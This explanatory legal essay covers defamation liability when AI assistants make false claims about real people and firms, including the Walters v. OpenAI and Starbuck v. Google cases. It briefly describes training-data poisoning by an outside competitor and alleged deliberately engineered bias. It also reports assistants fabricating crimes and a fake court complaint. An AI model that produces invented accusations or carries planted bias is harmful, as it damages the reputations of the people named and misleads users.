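# Who is liable when an AI assistant's trained-in bias disparages a real person or company

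## How a model comes to speak ill of someone, and what defamation law asks

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on them, as do the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. These products sometimes falsely state that a real person committed a crime or that a real business cheats its customers. Some of these people and businesses have sued for defamation, the branch of law that protects reputations against false statements. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine such suits in American courts in June 2026.

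Defamation law has adapted before, to the printing press, the telegraph and the internet, as Lidsky and Daves (2025) point out in *Inevitable Errors*. Language models are awkward for it because no person writes the offending sentence, though several parties may have contributed to it. A developer trains the model. A deployer may have built a product on a model that another company trained. A dataset host collects or distributes training text, and occasionally a poisoner plants material in that text to change how the model behaves. Which of them should be liable depends a good deal on how the model came to produce the sentence.

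### Five causes of the same false claim

Pellworth Windows, an invented company, replaces windows in Ohio and has never cheated anyone. A homeowner asks an AI assistant whether Pellworth is reliable. The assistant tells him that the firm defrauds its customers by collecting deposits and never doing the work. Other homeowners get much the same answer over the next two weeks.

Telling the possible causes apart requires some knowledge of how an assistant is built and used. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions get better. Whatever the model holds about Pellworth is spread across those numbers as tendencies for some words to follow others, not stored in a file on the firm. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of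 chosen examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Retrieval happens only when a user asks something. The product searches the web and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them without any change to its parameters.

The claim about Pellworth may be a hallucination, a false statement that the model generates and that appears in none of its sources. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a model fills the gap when it lacks reliable information. The wording of a question can prompt this. The law review site Jotwell gives the example of a user who asks which crimes a certain professor has been convicted of and gets an invented list of offences. A homeowner's question about what people complain about with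 Pellworth is similar, because the most likely continuation of a question about complaints against a small building firm is a story about a lost deposit.

With skewed training data, by contrast, the claim has a source. For example, one angry customer might have posted an accusation in 2019 that forty websites copied, while several hundred satisfied customers wrote nothing. The developer collected these pages without reading them and did not intend to disparage anyone.

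Deliberate design means that someone at the developer wanted the result. They could have picked fine-tuning examples that disparage Pellworth, or told the people who rate answers to reward hostility to the firm. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges something of this kind against Google. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court let his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go forward without deciding whether the allegation is true.

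In poisoning, the intent to harm comes from someone outside the company that develops the model. A competitor of Pellworth's might write a few hundred pages about swindled homeowners and put them where developers are likely to collect text. Researchers have tried this method in experiments.

The last possibility is an error at answer time, when the assistant summarises web pages badly. Microsoft's search engine Bing did this to Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator. Its AI summary began with his career and then, after the word "however", continued with the crimes of a different man, Jeffrey Battle, who had gone to prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The educator sued for $25 million, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, and in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling.

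A subtler case arose in 2026 and involved Sergii Grybniak, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had accused of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and the case settled without any admission. Grybniak's complaints against Google and X quote AI answers to the effect that a federal court had found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy observes that, in one of these answers, the statement that the regulator accused him of fraud seems quite true, but the statement about the court ruling does not. Newspapers are often sued for this kind of overstatement. UTS (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a German case that looks similar, in which an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers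 to scams.

Only some of these causes count as trained-in bias, which is a model's lasting tendency, stored in its learned parameters, to speak ill of a particular person, company or group.

| Cause | Origin of the claim | With web search off | Trained-in bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model's own composition | May persist | Only if it recurs steadily |
| Skewed training data | Lopsided or mistaken text about the company | Persists | Yes |
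| Deliberate design | A choice by people at the developer | Persists | Yes, if they made it through training |
| Poisoning | Text that an outsider planted in training data | Persists | Yes |
| Answer-time error | A bad summary of pages from a web search | Usually disappears | No |

A hallucination that appears only once is an accident. But if the model invents a fraud story about Pellworth in most conversations, something in its parameters makes that story likely, perhaps because the firm's name resembles a real swindler's. That fits the definition of a trained-in bias even though no source contains the claim. A developer can also produce hostile answers deliberately without any training, by adding a standing instruction to the model's input in every conversation. This may be worse for Pellworth, but the tendency is not in the parameters and goes away when somebody deletes the instruction.

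The simplest check is to switch web search off and ask again. If the fraud story disappears, the problem probably lay in the web pages or the summary of them. If it remains, it comes from the model or a standing instruction, but the check doesn't show whether the cause is hallucination, skewed data or poisoning. Repeating the test helps with this. If 70 out of 100 fresh conversations, with search off and a neutral question, produced the accusation against Pellworth, and only 5 in 100 produced it against other small window firms, the difference would be unlikely to be chance.

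The check can also miss a bias. A model biased against Pellworth might produce little criticism with search off and still turn a mixed set of reviews into a damning summary. One could test for this by keeping the retrieved pages the same, swapping in another firm's name, and seeing whether the summary becomes more favorable. Outsiders cannot always run these tests. An AI Overview is part of a search engine, and users can't turn the search off, so a plaintiff may need the developer's cooperation or a court order to test the underlying model. Asking the assistant to explain itself is a poor substitute, because the same word prediction produces both the explanation and the accusation.

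### The elements of a defamation claim

State law governs defamation in the United States, and the details vary by state, according to the legal guide of the Digital Media Law Project (DMLP). The federal Constitution limits what the states may do. The First Amendment likely protects AI output much as it protects human writing, but Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, adds that the amendment's established exceptions, including defamation, also apply to AI output.

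Courts commonly start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Judges often quote it, though it is not a statute. Section 558, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces, requires a false and defamatory statement about someone else, unprivileged publication to a third party, fault of at least negligence, and harm, which the plaintiff need not show for some kinds of statement. The Institute is now replacing this text. Its members approved the first defamation chapter of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* at their 2026 annual meeting, and lawyers may already cite the draft as the Institute's position.

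States list the elements of defamation differently. Delaware has five, including that the recipient understands that the statement is defamatory. Tennessee includes the fault requirement in its definition of defamation. The parties in Starbuck's case disagreed about which state's law applied, so the Delaware Superior Court set out both lists. It found that the choice made no difference on publication and actual malice.

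**The statement** must be false, must assert a fact, and must be defamatory, which under section 559 means that it tends to lower the subject's reputation in the community or to deter others from dealing with them. Pure opinion that implies no facts does not count, as CALI's casebook chapter *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* notes. A statement can also defame by implication, through true facts in a misleading arrangement. Bing's paragraph about Battle, for example, combined accurate facts about two different people. Public figures and anyone suing over a matter of public concern must prove falsity, while in purely private matters many states make the defendant prove truth. Falsity is seldom a major issue with AI output, since the accusations are often invented. There is more dispute over whether a reader who has seen a warning that the assistant makes mistakes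 would take its answer as a statement of fact.

The statement must also be **about the plaintiff**. Companies can sue as well as people, and the new Restatement has a section on defamation of legal entities. Members of a large group generally cannot sue over a statement about the group unless it refers to them individually. So a model with a trained-in bias against window installers as a group could do the trade a lot of damage without giving any single installer a claim.

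In defamation law, **publication** means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. Under section 577 of the Restatement, the communication may be intentional or careless. Quinn Emanuel writes that if the law treats the AI company as the speaker, an answer to a single user may be enough. An answer that a plaintiff gets by typing in their own name does not meet the definition if nobody else has read it.

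**Harm** can mean provable loss, such as a cancelled contract. The common law presumes harm from certain accusations, such as calling someone a criminal or a cheat in their trade, on the theory that these obviously hurt the person accused. The Supreme Court has limited that presumption in the same decisions that set the rules on fault.

### Public figures, private figures and fault

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) began with a newspaper advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters. An elected commissioner of Montgomery, Alabama, who was in charge of the police, won $500,000 without having to prove any financial loss. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that critics who must guarantee every fact, and who face almost unlimited damages for an error, will hold back true criticism along with false. The Court therefore barred public officials from recovering damages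 for statements about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. Three years later, *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* applied a recklessness standard to public figures who hold no office, and the actual malice test has governed their claims since.

Recklessness means that the defendant seriously doubted the statement was true and published it anyway. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, though the evidence can be circumstantial. The Delaware Superior Court lists some of the kinds that courts accept: a made-up story, a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, a motive to defame, and a refusal to admit a known error.

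Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for a family suing a police officer over the shooting of their son. MTSU's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* recounts that a magazine of the John Birch Society's founder called him a "Communist-fronter". In 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Gertz was neither an official nor a public figure, and it declined to extend the actual malice rule to private people, even where the subject is of public interest. States may choose their own standard for private plaintiffs as long as it requires fault. In practice the standard is usually negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. On matters of public concern, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover damages for actual injury, but not presumed or punitive damages.

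The law professor Eugene Volokh applies this scheme to AI companies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A company that knows its program is communicating a defamatory falsehood, or recklessly ignores the likelihood that it is, can be liable to anybody. A company that is only negligent can be liable to a private figure for proven harm. On matters of purely private concern, the Constitution might allow strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but almost all states require at least negligence.

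### Publishers, repeaters and distributors

How much a defendant must have known also depends on what it did with the statement. A newspaper that composes an accusation is its publisher, and the fault rules just described apply. Section 578 treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement as if they had published it originally, and *Start Spreading the News* (Buell, 2018) describes the common law rule in the same way. Putting "according to a forum post" in front of an accusation does not, by itself, protect the repeater from liability. Many courts do recognise a privilege for neutral news reports of charges made by reputable figures, which dates from a 1977 federal appeals court decision.

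Distributors get more room. A bookshop or newsstand passes on thousands of texts that its staff have not read, and section 581 makes it liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a text is defamatory. "Reason to know" is narrower than it may sound. The distributor must have information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact, and it has no general duty to go looking. In the California Court of Appeal's *Osmond v. EWAP, Inc* (1984), Kenneth Osmond, who had played Eddie Haskell as a child actor in the 1950s, lost a libel claim against a distributor because there was no real evidence of malice on the distributor's part. A property owner who learns of a defamatory notice on the premises and leaves it up can become liable in a similar way. (For online services, Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, displaces much of this when the content comes from someone else, and courts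 have yet to settle whether it covers AI answers.)

Which of these categories fits an assistant depends on what it produces. When the model invents the fraud story, the AI company looks like a publisher, because there is no earlier author it could be repeating. An answer that passes on a forum post's accusation looks like repetition. A product that only displayed the unaltered post would be close to a newsstand. Volokh argues that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookstores, and sometimes more so, because they make the program that generates the text and can do something about its errors. That seems right at least for invented claims, since booksellers don't help write the books they sell.

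This scheme also covers users. A homeowner who pastes the assistant's answer about Pellworth into a neighbourhood group has republished it, and the chat record will show what the homeowner asked and what warnings came with the answer.

### Whose state of mind counts

The law looks for knowledge, doubt or carelessness in people, but a language model is not a legal person and has no state of mind that a court could examine. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023), whose authors include computer scientists, uses the customary words "hallucinate" and "lie" but cautions that AI does not act "consciously or with purpose". Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two scholars drafting the new Restatement, told the National Constitution Center's *AI and Free Speech* programme that applying fault to a non-human entity is probably the biggest challenge in these cases.

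So far, actual malice has been taken to mean knowledge or recklessness on the part of the company, not the AI, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) put it when Starbuck sued Google. Delaware precedent further requires the plaintiff to show that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Combining what a salesperson knew with what an engineer did would not be enough.

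The engineers who trained the model had never heard of Pellworth, and nobody read the answer before the homeowner did. Quinn Emanuel asks how a company could know that a statement is false when it did not know the model would generate it. Volokh largely agrees that it could not know this at the design stage. His argument depends on notice, a message telling the company about a specific false statement. Once someone there has read the message and done a basic check, that person knows the statement is false, and a company that lets the model keep repeating it is acting with knowledge or recklessness. He compares this to a case in which a newspaper had access to recordings that might have cleared the plaintiff, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that such purposeful avoidance of the truth can amount to actual malice.

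Volokh thinks the company could add a filter instead of retraining the model. The filter would check each finished answer against a table of allegations already known to be false. He concedes that this would block some innocent mentions of a name and miss some rewordings of the libel. He would require only reasonable steps, and he would not make the company investigate an accusation that a credible source supports and its subject simply denies. Whether such a filter works well enough at scale is a factual question, and he would put the burden on the company to show that it doesn't.

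Quinn Emanuel objects that courts usually measure fault at the moment of publication, so a warning letter that arrives afterwards cannot make an earlier answer malicious. This objection is strong for a single hallucination but much weaker for trained-in bias, because the model generates a new answer for each user, and every answer after the letter is arguably a new publication by a company that has been warned. The persistence of the bias therefore makes fault easier to prove. But if the letter sat in a general inbox, a plaintiff who has to prove actual malice may still struggle to connect it to anyone responsible for the model's output.

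### Pellworth's claim, element by element

The claim that Pellworth takes deposits and never does the work is factual, and the firm should have little trouble disproving it with its invoices and completed jobs. If the assistant had said only that there are better window companies in Ohio, Pellworth would have no grounds to sue. The claim is also plainly about Pellworth, unless the answer was vague enough to mean another firm of that name. The developer will point to the warning under the chat box, but the warning's effect will depend on what homeowners saw and how they used the answer.

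To prove publication, Pellworth needs evidence that a homeowner received the model's answer. Its manager's screenshots are good evidence of what the model tends to produce, but they don't show that anyone else received it. A customer's testimony or the developer's logs would show that. If that customer cancelled a $14,000 order because of the answer, Pellworth also has proof of harm. Without such losses, it would have to rely on presumed damages. Fraud against consumers is very likely a matter of public concern, so Pellworth could get presumed damages only by proving actual malice, even as a private figure.

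A regional window firm that has stayed out of public controversy is probably a private figure and should have to show only negligence, although a company that had campaigned loudly over building standards might be treated as a public figure on that subject.

Fault depends almost entirely on why the model made the false statement. If people at the developer trained the model to disparage Pellworth, knowing the story to be false, they acted with actual malice, and the difficulty is finding the emails that prove it. If the model hallucinated the story or picked it up from lopsided data, Pellworth must identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and this one did not, such as testing the model's answers about small businesses or removing duplicate copies of a single accusation. If the assistant misread a web page, Pellworth must show the same kind of failure in the search and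 summary system, which a deployer may have built on another company's model. In each of these cases, Pellworth can strengthen its claim over any later answer by sending a letter that quotes the false sentence and attaches the invoices. If a competitor poisoned the training data, the competitor knew the story was false, but the developer may not have known until the letter arrived.

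## Walters v. OpenAI: the developer wins on warnings and fault

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first suit to accuse an AI developer of defamation over a hallucination. The plaintiff lacked much of the evidence that Pellworth would need. Only one person received the false statement from the model, and he never passed it on as true. The plaintiff sent no warning letter and claimed no loss. How far the ruling protects other developers depends on which of the court's reasons would hold if the plaintiff had stronger facts.

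### An invented lawsuit

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint, which he asked ChatGPT to summarise. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the exchange from the chat logs. This is OpenAI's account, but Walters describes ChatGPT's accusations in much the same way.

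Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave it only the link. This version of ChatGPT could not open web pages, and its first reply stated this. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, about an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer who had embezzled money. He tried once more, and the reply named the defendant as Mark Walters.

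Walters hosts two national radio shows on gun rights and had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. He had never held either post at SAF. As Riehl kept asking, ChatGPT generated the full text of a complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, supposedly accused Walters of fraud, embezzlement and falsifying records. The complaint had a docket number and looked official, Walters recalled in California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*.

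Riehl searched for the case and found nothing, and the case number belonged to an unrelated suit. He called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". This took about 90 minutes, and Riehl published none of it.

The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and neither got the accusation. Two attempts are a small sample, but nothing else in the record suggests that the model had a lasting tendency to accuse Walters. The accusation was a hallucination, and probably a one-off rather than a trained-in bias. A model that summarises a document it cannot open can draw only on the link, the conversation and whatever its parameters make likely.

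### Two years in court

Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI moved the case to federal court but then stopped trying to keep it there. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, it did so because showing that federal courts had jurisdiction meant revealing who its employees and investors were. The federal judge refused to make OpenAI pay Walters's attorney fees for the move. Law360's *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling* (2023) reports that Walters appealed that refusal, but the appeal did not concern whether ChatGPT had defamed him.

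Back in state court, OpenAI asked Judge Tracie Cason to dismiss the case, and she refused in January 2024. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is a few lines long and gives no reasons. In *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, Volokh notes that this is common in state courts and presumes that the judge agreed with much of what Walters had argued. The refusal was little indication of who would win, because at that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

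The two sides then gathered documents and testimony, and the testimony hurt Walters's case. In November 2024, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when no important fact is genuinely in dispute and the law favours the side that asked. Judge Cason granted it on May 19, 2025.

Walters's lawyer said afterwards that they were "considering our options", the ABA Journal reported. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), a review of the case fourteen months later, mentions no appeal. The ruling came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind the Delaware court that let Starbuck's suit go forward or the German courts that have ruled on AI answers.

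### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way.

The judge relied partly on OpenAI's general warnings. OpenAI cautioned in its terms of use that output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had used ChatGPT for months and had already seen it produce "flat-out fictional" answers.

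Her other reasons came from the conversation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary of the order, lists ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link and a later reply that its knowledge had a cutoff date, which was September 2021, long before SAF filed its lawsuit in Washington. Riehl also had the real complaint and knew what it was about.

OpenAI also argued that Riehl did not believe the output. Georgia precedent holds that a statement is not defamatory if nobody who read it took it as fact, and the court accepted OpenAI's argument. This is the shakiest part of the ruling. Walters (2025) points out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that Riehl testified that the answers were "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's message that it had no internet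 access, because it then produced convincing statements that it did. His business partner thought the accusation might be true and suggested asking Gottlieb.

OpenAI answered that Riehl saw at once that the summary didn't match the complaint. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI concedes in a footnote that Riehl suspected for a time that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. On summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, and a jury could have found that Riehl half believed the accusation until Gottlieb corrected him. The cutoff date also helps OpenAI less because the message about it appeared well after the accusation.

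However, the reasonable-reader test does not depend on Riehl's private beliefs. Judge Cason wrote that the lack of defamatory meaning "alone is sufficient" for summary judgment, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, but she also addressed fault and damages.

### Why releasing a model that errs was not negligence

In a Georgia defamation case, negligence means falling short of the skill and care that a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would use. Plaintiffs usually prove this with an expert who can describe the profession's practices. Walters had no expert. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, but OpenAI had denied it in a section of its motion.

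OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that every major language model can hallucinate and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, including by fine-tuning its models on human feedback. Nobody contradicted him, and Judge Cason found that OpenAI had used reasonable care, citing the company's "industry-leading efforts" against hallucination and its repeated warnings to users.

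Walters argued instead that OpenAI was at fault for releasing ChatGPT when it knew the product made up facts about people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in June 2023 that getting hallucinations to "a much, much better place" would take a year and a half or two years. He had also said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else alive did.

The judge replied that this would in effect be strict liability. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes be wrong. If that knowledge plus one false answer amounted to negligence, a developer would be liable for every defamatory error no matter how careful it had been, and could avoid liability only by not running a language model at all. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her as adding that Walters had found no case that treats a publisher as negligent merely because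 it knows it can make a mistake.

This is a convincing answer to Walters, who produced neither an error rate nor a specific precaution that OpenAI had left out. But a known error rate can still be relevant to negligence. Carmakers know that some of their cars will crash, and that alone doesn't make them negligent, but it is a reason to expect good brakes. A plaintiff could combine the error rate with a specific precaution that the developer left out. They might even show that the model invented crimes so often that a careful company would have delayed its release.

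A clinic at New York University School of Law had urged the judge to take roughly this approach. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), the clinic called both parties' positions "all-or-nothing" and proposed asking whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Volokh suggests one possible design in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, where the company would check that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data. Such a check might well have caught the *Gottlieb v. Walters* complaint, which ChatGPT presented as the text of a real document, but no one gave the court evidence that OpenAI could have run one in 2023. In *Large Libel Models* (2023), Volokh concedes that arguments over feasible designs would require lay judges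 and juries to evaluate complicated technical claims.

Goldman, a law professor who is critical of the lawsuit, sees a different problem in the ruling. If courts judge care by industry practice, the largest developer more or less sets its own standard and will probably always meet it, but smaller companies without OpenAI's resources may not.

### The public figure and his missing damages

Walters had to prove more than negligence because Judge Cason held that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has entered a particular public controversy and must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. Walters called himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", and his radio show reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute period.

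Walters accepted that he was well known among gun owners but denied that there was any controversy for him to join. Nobody had been debating embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT made up the allegation, and Georgia courts do not let a defendant turn someone into a public figure by inventing the controversy. His argument has merit and will come up again, because a hallucinated scandal is always new. But courts define the controversy broadly, and OpenAI defined it as the advocacy of gun rights groups, including corruption within them. An allegation that Walters stole from one of these groups bears on whether the public should listen to him about guns.

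On actual malice, Walters argued that by repeatedly warning users that its product makes things up, OpenAI had admitted knowing that it spreads falsehoods. The court required knowledge about the particular output. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the judge's finding that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that "the output Riehl received would probably be false". Under its ordinary definition, actual malice concerns the statement that the plaintiff complains of, so knowing that some answers will be wrong does not establish it.

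The damages ruling was simpler. Walters agreed under oath that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had celebrated the lawsuit's "massive publicity" in messages to friends. He asked for presumed damages instead, since ChatGPT had accused him of a crime, but the judge held that his admission rebutted the presumption. She also considered the subject a matter of public concern, so presumed damages would have required actual malice. Walters had compared his case to one in which the Supreme Court treated a false credit report as a private matter. That report went to five subscribers, while ChatGPT's answer went to one person. Georgia allows punitive damages for libel only if the plaintiff first asks for a correction or retraction, which Walters had not done. He argued that asking would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not take back a finished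 conversation.

Each of the three grounds (no defamatory meaning, no fault, no damages) was enough on its own to defeat the claim. On fault, the negligence finding would have been enough even if Walters had been a private figure. His public status mattered only because it required him to prove actual malice, which he could not do. Bar and Bench reported that the claim also failed for lack of publication, but Loeb & Loeb, Goldman and Tedone all list only these three grounds. OpenAI had raised lack of publication only in a footnote.

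### The trouble with relying on warnings

Goldman observes that if general warnings were enough to stop an answer from being defamatory, there would be little left to litigate. Every large developer would print a warning under the text box to protect itself from libel claims.

Volokh made the best case against that result before the ruling, in *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*. He writes that a newspaper that falsely calls a man a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that the story might be inaccurate, still less by printing a general warning on its front page. The rule that makes people liable for repeating an accusation applies even if they say they don't believe it, and a notice that an answer *may* be wrong expresses much less doubt than that. There are narrow exceptions, such as a privilege to tell a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee steals, but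 nobody would need that privilege if calling something a rumour were already a defence.

The terms of use also cannot work as a waiver, because the person defamed never agreed to them. Volokh accepts that labelling something as fiction or parody can work, since the reader then takes none of it as fact. But OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a source of fiction. Walters found support for this in Georgia case law, which holds that even the label "novel" does not settle whether readers could take a passage as fact about a real person.

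OpenAI cited decisions in which cautious wording had protected a speaker, but they fit this case poorly because those speakers had hedged the statement itself. In one, the Better Business Bureau had merely advised caution in dealing with the plaintiff, and others concerned opinions or predictions. ChatGPT's answer about Walters was detailed and unhedged, and the warning appeared separately at the bottom of the screen.

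A better reply is that Judge Cason did not rely on general warnings alone. Riehl had the court file himself and had read a message saying that ChatGPT could not open it, whereas a newspaper reader has no way of knowing that the reporter never saw the file. It is hard to see how a sensible person in Riehl's position could have accepted the answer as a summary of the file, regardless of the disclaimer under the text box.

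*The First Stab Theory* also sets out what Volokh calls perhaps the strongest argument for giving AI companies immunity, which is that an AI answer is useful as a tentative start to the user's own research. AEI defends the outcome in *Walters* on similar grounds, saying it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and pushes journalists to verify what they are given. This reasoning works for a journalist, whose job includes checking, but it is much weaker for a homeowner choosing a window company, who has no reason to investigate Pellworth when there are ten other firms to call. Volokh gives the example of a doctor whose patients leave after reading a false rumour in a gossip paper. The doctor can sue the paper even if the patients were gullible.

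The ruling is persuasive about Riehl, but it is weak authority for the claim that a standing notice protects a developer from everyone. Tedone expects even the reasoning about Riehl to become less persuasive, because as people come to trust AI answers, they will increasingly take them as fact despite any notice.

### If the accusation had continued after a complaint

Suppose Walters had sent OpenAI a letter with proof that the embezzlement story was false, and ChatGPT had kept generating the story for thousands of users for months.

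Most of the first ground would disappear. Those users would not have the real complaint, and a model that can search the web would not show them a message about a missing internet connection. Some of them would believe the story. The developer would be left with its general warnings, the part of the argument that Volokh's objection weakens most.

The strict liability argument would not help OpenAI much either. Walters would be complaining that OpenAI left one known falsehood in circulation, not that it released a fallible product, and a company can act on one falsehood without guaranteeing that every answer is true. White testified that OpenAI could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of all output as the model generates it. Checking for one accusation against one person is a far smaller job, though a plaintiff would still need an expert to show that it can be done. Industry custom could still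 be an obstacle, because Georgia largely lets a profession set its own standard of care. If no developer blocked known falsehoods, OpenAI could argue that it had followed industry practice.

If ChatGPT kept repeating the accusation, Walters would still be a public figure and would still have to prove actual malice. He failed to prove it in 2025 because no one at OpenAI knew about the statement. A letter that reached the right people would establish that knowledge for later answers, in line with the notice argument on The Volokh Conspiracy. Walters also complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything after he sued to prevent a repetition. OpenAI's silence could not show what anyone knew when Riehl got his answer, but it would be one of the first things a jury wanted to hear about if the accusation had continued.

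Damages would also be easier to prove, since thousands of readers might include a sponsor who cancelled or a station that dropped the show. The retraction request that Walters thought pointless would have been worth sending, because it would have met Georgia's condition for punitive damages and told someone at OpenAI about the false statement.

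## Starbuck v. Google: the claim that bias was engineered

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, alleges several facts that were missing from Walters's case: Google's models generated false claims that he had committed crimes for two years, he and his lawyers complained repeatedly, and strangers read the claims. He also accuses Google of deliberately building this hostility into its models. His main evidence is an answer that one of the models generated.

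On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not find that Google had done what Starbuck alleges. She also did not decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. She noted in a footnote that she was taking no position on that question.

### From Bard to the 22 statements

Starbuck's complaint, also titled *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, begins with Bard, the chatbot that Google opened for early access in March 2023. That December, Starbuck found that Bard was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer, with links to articles, videos and books that did not exist. Bard also generated arguments for executing him but refused to argue that the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez should be put to death, which Starbuck takes as a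 sign of political animus.

On December 13, 2023, Starbuck posted about this on X and tagged Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and the scientist Jeff Dean. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. She knew two engineers who worked on Bard and asked him to email her the details. In February 2024 he posted again and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on Bard, who then followed him on X. Two days later, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had just resigned.

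Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. The complaint gives few dates for the next year and a half. Starbuck's lawyers sent letters to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them.

All 22 statements in the suit were made after those letters, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, and four place Starbuck at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, although he was at home in Tennessee that day. Others include claims that he has a criminal record, that he abused an ex-wife, who does not exist, and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in a car park. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. The complaint attributes those from August 14 to 21 to a chatbot called Gemma and most of the later ones to Gemini.

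Bard produced none of the 22 statements, though Claims Journal (2026) reported that the ruling could make Google liable for what Bard said. Google's spokesperson José Castañeda also focused on Bard the day Starbuck sued, when PPC Land quoted him as saying that the issues mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023". This fairly describes the background to the suit, but it does not answer the claims about August 2025. Bard matters mainly as evidence of what people at Google already knew by then.

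Starbuck is asking for more than $15 million, punitive damages, and an order barring Google's products from repeating any statement the court finds defamatory.

### The earlier suit against Meta

Starbuck had already sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in April 2025. According to his complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an X user posted a screenshot in August 2024 of a response from the assistant Meta AI that placed him at the Capitol riot. His lawyers sent Meta a letter the same day. A lawyer for Meta replied that the company was investigating, but Meta AI kept repeating the story to people, including the president of a Washington think tank. An email from Facebook's support address meanwhile advised Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content", although Meta's own model had generated it.

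Meta eventually removed Starbuck's name from the assistant's written answers. In April 2025 he learned that a new voice feature was telling users he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot and that the authorities should consider taking his children away. If this is accurate, Meta had probably suppressed his name in one product without changing the model's underlying tendency to make such claims.

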